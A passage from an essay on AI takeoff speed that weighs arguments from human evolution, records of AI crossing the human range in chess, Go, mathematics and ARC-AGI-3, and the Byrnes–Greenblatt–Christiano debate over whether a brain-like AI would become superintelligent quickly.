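Hanson, by contrast, concludes from the same history that the new human brains mattered mainly because they helped people spread innovations. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he counts only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of human capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans could not immediately support a larger population than their ancestors, but their ability to do so grew faster. Hanson thinks farming and industry also raised growth mainly by helping innovations spread. He adds that science needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change in the brain.

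Vinding sees the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans as a step from zero to one. People have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, and acquiring these for the first time is a step that can't be repeated. The evolutionary neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that language and writing developed to suit brains we already had, which makes people seem more different from apes than they are biologically.

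If these writers are right, getting from a brain that could build on other people's discoveries to spacecraft required much more effort than the short time suggests. Evolution produced that brain in a few million years, but the rest took the work of billions of people over thousands of generations. So an AI with a somewhat better brain than ours would not automatically gain as large an advantage over us as we have over chimpanzees.

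Yudkowsky replies that brains and culture cannot be neatly separated. Chimpanzees with a perfect way of passing on knowledge would probably still never learn linear algebra. He also doubts that people have already gained all they can from sharing knowledge. The printing press arrived long after language and still brought enormous gains. People share what they know slowly, through speech and writing, while AI systems might copy whole skills from each other. He acknowledges that going from no shared knowledge to a little may be worth more than any later improvement, and says growth records can hardly settle the matter.

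Language models complicate both accounts. They learn from a large part of everything people have written, so they absorbed much of human culture well before reaching human level. Matching us will not suddenly give them that gain again. Copying newly learned skills between systems would be a further gain, possibly a large one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the wider analogy, in which AI abilities suddenly take off during training as human civilisation did after the brain evolved.

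### What evolution was selecting for

In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for the abilities that made people powerful, which are those used in technology, science and the accumulation of culture. Chimpanzees survive by finding food, avoiding danger and getting on with other chimpanzees, and this only partly requires the same abilities. So it should not be surprising if simple changes to a chimpanzee would greatly improve these abilities.

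On this account, evolution left some easy improvements unused for a long time. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* describes evolution as starting to select for science or culture at some point, which made progress look sudden. AI companies, by contrast, test their systems on programming and science all the time and make money from improvements, so they should find the easy ones early. Christiano therefore expects AI to improve more continuously.

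According to a comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, simple changes of this kind must exist, since humans evolved. It is unclear whether engineers are overlooking a similar change. They sometimes do, but perhaps not for long. They may have started training language models to reason at length a year or two later than they could have, whereas the change in human evolution was available for millions of years before it happened.

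I think Christiano's argument is a strong reason not to expect another jump like the one from apes to humans, but only a weak reason to expect slow progress beyond human level, because it does not show that the later improvements are hard to find.

### Luck and observers

Shulman and Bostrom raise a problem for any argument from our own evolution. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might need so much luck that it appears on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Our existence may therefore be no evidence of how hard it was.

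Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers, so the fact that we evolved cannot alone show whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. The self-indication assumption treats our existence as evidence for theories on which many observers exist. It strongly favours easy evolution, almost regardless of the fossil evidence, which some people see as a reason to reject the assumption.

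Even on the first approach, the timing of events provides some evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, perhaps a quarter or a third of an hour each, because anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread widely over Earth's history, however improbable each one was.

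Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one such step is likely in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thinks even one is implausible in so short a time. Octopuses, crows and elephants share an ancestor that resembled a tiny worm, and each developed complex learning and tool use separately. The earlier evolution of clever animals from simple nervous systems therefore probably did not require extreme luck.

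The selection effect therefore most weakens estimates of how hard the early steps were, such as the evolution of the first cells or neurons. The idea that the last stretch was short is still fairly plausible, though it may have depended on one lucky event. Language is an obvious candidate, since no other species has anything comparable.

A larger difficulty is that the effort evolution needed may be a poor guide to the effort engineers need. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Even the lower figure comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations over the year, about 600 billion times as many as were used to train Grok 4. They expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste, but could not say whether this would save a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. Modern AI has advanced a great deal using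 a tiny fraction of evolution's total. If that total is such a poor guide, the relative lengths of evolution's steps may be too.

### Moravec's paradox

The skills on the peaks of Moravec's landscape of human abilities, such as seeing and moving, are also among the oldest. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that evolution has had little time to refine it. Researchers now use the term Moravec's paradox for the resulting mismatch between what people find hard and what takes a lot of computation.

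The evolution of the human brain suggests that there is plenty of room above human level in reasoning. Yudkowsky observes that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which hardly looks like the limit of what a mind can do. He also describes human intelligence as a small addition to what chimpanzees already have. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety years to match modern humans.

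But language models learned to write essays and programs without passing through a stage that resembled a rat or an ape. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in 2013. He wrote that if the last step to human-level AI turned out to be slow, he would suspect that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on many tasks without building anything like one.

If machines master reasoning first, the last obstacles to matching people may be abilities that evolved before reasoning did, such as making sense of a cluttered scene or noticing what another person wants. Many kinds of skilled intellectual work rely on these abilities. Moravec's paradox therefore supports the view that matching people in every ability is harder than surpassing them at reasoning, but it gives no reason to expect AI to follow evolution's timetable.

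## How long AI takes to pass from weak to superhuman in single skills

In some single skills, machines have gone from beginner to far better than any person, so we can compare their progress below and above human level. The best records come from games, which, unlike general intelligence, have a scale that works the same way for people and machines.

### Chess

The Elo system rates chess players by their results against each other. A player who is d points ahead of an opponent should on average score this share of the points:

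1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent of the available points, and a player rated 800 above about 99 per cent. AI Impacts is a research project on the history and future of AI. In its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Katja Grace puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1,500 and a professional at 2,200. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014.

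The first complete chess program appeared in 1957 and played at beginner level, with a rating of about 800 by Moravec's estimate. A strong club player has a rating of around 1,800, according to Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. The largest computers reached that level in the late 1970s. Home machines took longer, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best one of 1984 a rating of 1,631. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, who had a rating of 2,795.

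Deep Blue's win in a single match does not prove that it was the better player. Grace therefore dates superhuman chess from 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. By July 2020 the best program on that list had reached 3,558, which implies an expected score of about 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak.

The rate of progress before and after human level depends on which date we use:

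| When machines reached the top human level | Elo points gained per year before | Elo points gained per year after, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, if Deep Blue equalled Kasparov | 50 | 33 |
| 2006, when Rybka passed the human record | 43 | 47 |

The first row understates the speed of later progress, because Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer and the Swedish list covers ordinary computers, which took about nine years to catch up. The second row is the fairer comparison. The early ratings are rough, so the difference between 43 and 47 means little. Programs improved at about the same speed before and after they passed the best human players.

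But they needed more and more effort to do it, both below and above human level. According to Moravec, the number of moves that machines could explore grew ten-million-fold up to Deep Blue. That is seven tenfold increases for about 2,000 points, or about 285 points for each. At that rate, the 656 points between Rybka and the best program of 2020 would have taken another 200-fold increase. Progress did not slow, because computers and algorithms improved fast enough to make up for the extra effort.

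Better algorithms seem to account for much of the improvement in chess programs after they reached human level. The ordinary computers in *A closer look at chess scalings* ran at 4 MHz in 1984, 1,200 MHz in 2005 and 3,600 MHz in 2020. Clock speed therefore rose 300-fold by 2005 but only threefold after that, though it leaves out other improvements in chips. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested versions of Stockfish, a leading program, and attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the last decade's gains to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

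People wrote the chess programs throughout this period. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, comes closest to being an exception. In 2017 it beat Stockfish and reached a rating of just under 3,500, according to AI Impacts. But people designed its learning method, and AlphaZero did not design a better one. Chess therefore shows fairly clearly how difficulty changes when machines do not design their successors. There is no sign of a barrier at human level or of the work getting easier beyond it.

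### Go

Go programs stayed weak for much longer. Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then through the amateur dan ranks to 9 dan professional. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and thinks programs had passed beginner level by 1987. Around 2009 they began to hold low dan ranks, the level of a strong amateur, on a popular Go server. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached about 7 dan there in January 2016.

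Two months later AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in all three games. By October a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Grace reasons that if the May version could have won more than 11 per cent of games against Ke Jie, the October version must have been better than any human player.

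Go programs took about thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman, but less than two to get from top amateur level to better than the best professional. Effort rose sharply in those last two years. The first AlphaGo paper had twenty authors, who could use Google's computers. The Future of Life Institute notes that the teams working on rival programs were much smaller, including one or two people at Facebook.

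AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, starting from random moves. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tracks its progress using DeepMind's graph of one training run. Its rating was about 2,400 after 15 hours, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player, and about 4,000 after 40 hours, somewhat above that of the best. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has used the program's successor, AlphaZero, as an analogy for more general AI.

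Greenblatt converts this into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's abilities spread around the average. In a profession of 2 million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and the best person is nearly five above. AlphaGo Zero gained about 1.9 standard deviations for 2.7 times as much computation, or a little over four for a tenfold increase.

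Greenblatt's own estimate is lower, at two to four standard deviations. Comparing two moments in a single run can make progress look too fast, partly because a run of a different length would have used a different size of network. DeepMind's larger final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings. Greenblatt also suspects that the original AlphaGo moved through the human range much more slowly, and that the gain would be closer to one standard deviation if the program could not search ahead while playing.

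DeepMind trained the final version for only 40 days, and its rating reached 5,185. But progress beyond human level required a steep rise in effort. The smaller network had gained its last 1,600 points, which brought it just past the best human player, by training for 2.7 times as long. Gaining roughly 1,200 more took a network twice as deep and 24 times as much training time.

Greenblatt estimates that language models improve by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with very wide error bars. Part of the evidence comes from exams that both people and models have taken. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, a law school entrance test, by 1.9 on a calculus exam and by 0.5 on the SAT. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had ten to thirty times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on its predecessor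 by about one standard deviation in competitive programming, and o3 had about ten times as much compute as o1.

If the best member of a profession is five standard deviations above the median, a language model would need about 15,000 times as much effective compute to go from the median to the best, compared with 18 to 300 times at the rate for AlphaGo Zero. Ho and colleagues' central estimates imply that effective compute has been growing about thirtyfold a year, and at that pace the improvement would take about three years. At Greenblatt's figure of fifteenfold a year, it would take about three and a half.

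These are averages over a range that may not be equally hard throughout. Based on past cases of AI crossing the human range, Greenblatt expects AI to move through the level of the very best people more slowly than the calculation implies. The estimate is even less certain above the human range. The best AI researchers get much more done than good ones, so greater ability still seems to help at the top of that range, but further gains could soon start to help much less.

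### Draughts and image recognition

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first draughts program to 1951 and the first beginner-level play to between 1956 and 1961. The famous 1962 win by Arthur Samuel's program over a Connecticut champion, Robert Nealey, was less impressive than it sounds, because Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and no recognised master had ever won it.

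In 1994 the program Chinook became world checkers champion after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team worked out how either side can always force a draw. A program that never loses can improve only at beating weak players. People like Tinsley may already have been close to perfect. If the best possible performance in other kinds of intellectual work is close to the best human level, AI cannot go far beyond people in that work.

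Among the older cases, AI crossed the human range fastest in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) looks at a test in which a system gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19 per cent, and the better of two trained people had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The best entry in the 2010 contest got 28.2 per cent wrong. A neural network called AlexNet reduced this to 15.3 per cent in 2012, and another network reached 4.5 per cent in 2015. AI took at least 14 years to match untrained people and three more to pass the better of the trained people.

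Very few people practise this task, though, so the trained person was not comparable to a chess champion. With a few thousand serious competitors, the best human score would probably have been better, and AI would have taken longer to pass from weak to superhuman.

| Skill | Beginner | Strong amateur | Level with the best people | Clearly superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956–1961 | 1962 at the earliest | 1994 | by 2007 |
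| Chess | 1957 | late 1970s | 1997 | 2006 |
| Go | by 1987 | about 2009 | 2016–2017 | October 2017 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | no record | 2015 (one trained person) | no clear date |

In StarCraft, a fast computer strategy game, AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

In games with long records, the range of human skill is wide, and programs took decades to cross it. This is hard to reconcile with the popular scale that puts the average person and Einstein two points apart. Chess programs beat beginners in 1960 but took another 37 years to beat the world champion. Later crossings were shorter, most likely because effort was growing faster by then.

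### Mathematics

Mathematics is closer to the work a human-level AI would have to do, and machines have gone most of the way from weak to superhuman at it in about five years. In 2021 OpenAI released a set of word problems for schoolchildren, and its best system solved a little over half of them. By 2023 GPT-4 was solving 92 per cent.

The next level up is the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school pupils, which has six problems worth 42 points in all. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, working from the ordinary wording within the contest's time limit. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and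 Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores.

By May 2026, AI had begun to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. That month an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture limits how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

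In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI published the proof and a version in Lean, a proof-checking language, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

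In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a Lean version of the more general form of the hypothesis.

AI took about four years to go from school word problems to an olympiad gold medal, and another sixteen months to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis. Before 2026, few people would have expected the second step to be so much shorter, and the results have changed some forecasts for AI as a whole.

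Still, it is hard to say exactly how these systems compare with the best mathematicians. A chess rating depends on wins and losses against many opponents, but a list of solved problems leaves out those that AI companies tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that other people can use, and no contest measures this. The results do show that AI can go beyond what people had achieved in at least some parts of mathematics, and that it did so soon after matching gifted teenagers.

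### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how efficiently a system learns something new. Chess programs and language models, by contrast, had a great deal of practice at what they do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of original puzzle games played on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

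The score depends on how many moves a player takes. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves taken by the people who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1 per cent.

By July the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was still only 7.8 per cent, although the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks. OpenAI attributes much of the low score to the test setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again. It also dropped the earliest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public practice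 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | below 1% | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (practice games only) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with an adapted setup. Many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different setups. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent, listed in ARC Prize's *Results*, also required the adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

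ARC Prize reports results from both setups because they measure different things. The standard setup treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass the test that way. The adapted setup is closer to how people use the models, and arguably to how people play, since people can remember their plans from one move to the next.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the practice games, so 100 per cent is well above average. AI systems therefore went from very poor to better than most of the public in about six months.

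However, the test can't show how they compare with the best human players, because ARC Prize did not select its testers for skill at puzzles. The score is also capped at 100 per cent, so it can't measure progress from here.

Cheaper systems have followed quickly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a freely available model that reached 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Frieder credits the result to many small improvements to the model, its training and the way it takes notes, rather than to any single change.

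### How far the comparison reaches

Most of these skills have answers that a computer can check. The ARC Prize paper argues that current reasoning models can automate a field given enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether their answers are right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise expects the best results where answers are verifiable, and plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result, but nobody can get that kind of feedback on running a hospital or choosing a research programme that will succeed in ten years.

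Researchers also choose to measure skills that are easy to score, so the record probably overstates how quickly AI improves across intellectual work. Training on similar puzzles can add to the overstatement. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, used the test's colour code without being told what it was. Its training data probably included many such puzzles.

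AI systems that solve research problems still get some easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models they tested got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly every time, over repeated tries and four versions of the question. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent on this stricter measure (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

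The questions are not typical, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those based on a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The top models could answer every kind of question at least some of the time, so their main weakness is inconsistency, which matters in a job where one mistake can ruin a week's work.

Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved vision, and letting the models think longer helped much less with vision than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect these weaknesses. They mean that a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis without matching people at everything.

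Crossing times are a poor measure of difficulty unless we also know how much effort went in, and effort rose during every crossing. If effective compute grew thirtyfold a year, it would have grown about 800,000-fold in the four years between school word problems and olympiad gold. If it had only doubled each year, as the computing power available to AI programs did in the 1990s, the same growth would have taken about twenty years, as long as the crossing in StarCraft took.

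## Whether most of the work is done before a system looks impressive

Chess programs and language models both improved in visible steps, but some researchers expect a future kind of AI to remain unimpressive until one missing method is in place. It would then need very little more work to become superintelligent. If they are right, nearly all the difficulty comes before human level, and the steady progress of today's systems is a poor guide to what will happen beyond that level.

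### One missing method

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* that most of the work is done before a system looks impressive. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. He expects someone to find it eventually, probably in 5 to 25 years, and to build what he calls brain-like AGI. He estimates that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would then take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his reading, the same step takes millions of person-years in AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence within a few years.

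Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest Byrnes expects the step to take. At the other extreme, a single training run might produce the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week. A million person-years of work would take 50,000 human researchers twenty years, so a scenario like AI 2027 can be fast only if AI systems do most of the research. In Bostrom's terms, that scenario has high recalcitrance and even higher optimisation power. Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, which would make the step quick even without extra effort.

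Part of Byrnes's evidence comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the cortex uses one general learning method rather than a collection of specialised tools. The instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and simulations based on the competing theories do nothing useful. So there is at least one very powerful way of learning that engineers have not found.

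Byrnes also argues that a brain-like learner would have to start from nothing and work things out for itself, as children did when they created Nicaraguan Sign Language without a grammatical language to learn from. Language models, by contrast, become useful early because they get their abilities from a vast amount of human writing. He compares a brain-like learner to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become far better than any person. Anything that could stop such a learner from passing human level would probably have stopped it much earlier.

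Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and that training it would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so Byrnes's system would take about 2 × 10^22. That is 25,000 times fewer than Grok 4 took, and a fifth of what the brain performs in thirty years by Moravec's estimate. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system.

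Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years depends partly on where he starts counting. He starts when the new kind of AI does valuable intellectual work that language models cannot do, and he agrees that getting there will be hard. But language models keep improving. In 2025 a new design could have stood out by solving an olympiad problem that they could not, but by late 2026 it would have to beat systems that prove famous conjectures. As language models improve, a new design must be closer to superintelligence before it counts as impressive, so the remaining step will look shorter.

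Byrnes argues that such a powerful method could exist without anyone having found it, because useful ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof might still turn out to be simple. AI has since helped to prove it, which fits his point that an answer can exist long before anyone finds it. But the proof also challenges his expectation that language models would be ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a software library. Systems that can settle old conjectures might well find the missing method themselves, and then much machine research would come before his 30 person-years.

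### Whether a mediocre version comes first

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano made a general argument against sudden jumps. He argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would still have an enormous effect. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself will therefore come before one that is great at it. On his account, if a company could raise the money to build an AI capable of taking over the world, another could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, built a weaker one and made huge profits.

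Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, so the world would look very strange before the fastest growth began. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

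In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first but denies that they must come years earlier or have much effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, he argues, a mediocre self-improving AI might precede a great one by a month.

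The example he returns to most is the difference between chimpanzees and people. For self-improvement, though, he uses a nuclear chain reaction, where everything depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If the number is k and k is below 1, one starting neutron leads to a limited total:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At k = 0.999 the total is 1,000 and the reaction dies out. At k = 1.001 it doubles about every 700 generations. A tiny change in the material is therefore enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

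The example shows that small improvements can have large effects. But the same formula gives a total of 10 neutrons at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, so anyone measuring the reaction would see it getting stronger well before it ran away. Their warning time would depend on how fast k was rising. Christiano's argument establishes the order of events but, as Yudkowsky rightly says, not how much time separates them.

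For language models, the mediocre stage has lasted for years. Companies have earned billions from systems that were clearly worse than skilled people at most jobs, and have used them in their own research. Christiano was right about language models, but Byrnes can accept this because his claim is about a different kind of AI.

### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that a simple core implies a short period of research. A 30-page guide could explain most of how modern language models work, but it took many years to find out what belongs in it. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

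Greenblatt expects the first versions of any new method to be inefficient. To match top experts, they might need a thousand times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, though they would already be better than people at some tasks. Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, that is about 10^26 operations, roughly what leading companies now use to train a model. The new method would therefore first become powerful in a large data centre, and making it as efficient as the brain would take further research. Greenblatt thinks someone would use such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

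This also answers a challenge in the original post. Byrnes argues that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let a system do impressive things but kept it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one, since developers could quickly add more chips, speed the system up and copy it. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. For Greenblatt, the obstacle is inefficiency, because developers cannot easily add more chips if the system already needs most of the chips they have.

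Another comment on the post argues from evolution against the idea of a single missing piece. Evolution works by small changes, each useful when it appears. If the brain depends on, say, twenty innovations, an AI with only some of them should also be useful, though perhaps very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take a long time. Another commenter objects that engineers may copy the parts in a different order. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

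Byrnes replies that a system with only some of the parts would not do anything language models can't, so it would not count as impressive yet. This preserves the figure of 30 person-years, but mostly by starting the count later. It does not show that all the useful parts must be in place before the system can do anything new.

The two also disagree about combining the new method with human data. Greenblatt expects developers to train a brain-like system on huge amounts of human writing as well, so that it becomes useful earlier and improves more gradually. Byrnes thinks this would interfere with the system's learning. He argues that when people hear something they do not understand, they ask what it means, whereas a language model learns to produce the same words in the same situation. He thinks giving a person that reflex would make it harder for them to learn. Greenblatt answers that people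 learn a great deal by imitation, and that engineers only need to find some way to use the data, even if brains have none.

Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this analogy fits Greenblatt's own view better. The older Go programs already played as well as strong amateurs, and AlphaGo needed Google's computers and a large team to beat the best professionals. By analogy, language models would first take over much of human work, and a well-funded company would then overtake them during a year or two of heavy computing. That is still fast, but it takes far more resources than a project in a basement would have.

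### Whether many small improvements are necessary

During this exchange Byrnes asked what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of. The step to superintelligence might take only 30 person-years if researchers find most of the possible efficiency soon after they find the right method, but it cannot if a new kind of AI needs thousands of small improvements before it works well.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse training became. Together, the innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the MIT group behind the paper, most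 of the overall gain comes from a few innovations that help more as training runs get bigger.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses these results to answer Greenblatt. One of the innovations that depend on scale was the switch to the transformer from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Another was a correction in 2022 to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If companies had adopted the transformer and then built bigger models without changing the algorithms again, its lead over LSTMs would still have grown, and the usual way of measuring would have counted this as yearly algorithmic progress. Excluding these two changes, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have made training at most about ten times as efficient since 2018, or 30 per cent a year.

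He checks this against GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. A recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

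The factors multiply to 600, but the breakdown is a guess, and other combinations would also fit that total. If the breakdown is about right, the largest single saving came from better text. Byrnes argues that a brain-like learner would not depend on carefully chosen text and would need so little computing power that researchers could test ideas quickly. Both differences would leave less slow work to do after the main discovery.

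Byrnes calls this weak evidence and notes that he has never trained a language model. His estimate also covers only efficiency in the first stage of training, so it leaves out changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as teaching models to reason at length. He agrees that these changes are important, and according to Kaplan, training after the first stage explains why successive Claude models improved. Language models have needed several more ideas since the transformer to reach their current abilities. A brain-like design might be complete from the start, but the history of language models gives no particular reason to expect that.

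### Unused chips and unread text

A new method would have a larger immediate effect if the resources it needed already existed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls such a stock of resources an overhang. There is a hardware overhang if, when someone writes human-level software, the world already has far more computing power than the software needs. The developers could then run many copies, or run one much faster, without waiting for new chips. There is a content overhang if a system that learns to read well can immediately absorb everything people have written. Both lower recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, just after human level, because large gains then need little research.

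Language models seem to have used up much of the spare data and computing power in getting this far. They have already learned from a large part of what people have written. In the comments on a later post by Byrnes, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, readers compare this text to a fossil fuel and disagree about how much is left. One expects data to limit progress more than computing power does within two to four years. Another notes that people keep writing more, although AI produces a growing share of new text. Few chips are idle either, since companies already have to keep buying more for training.

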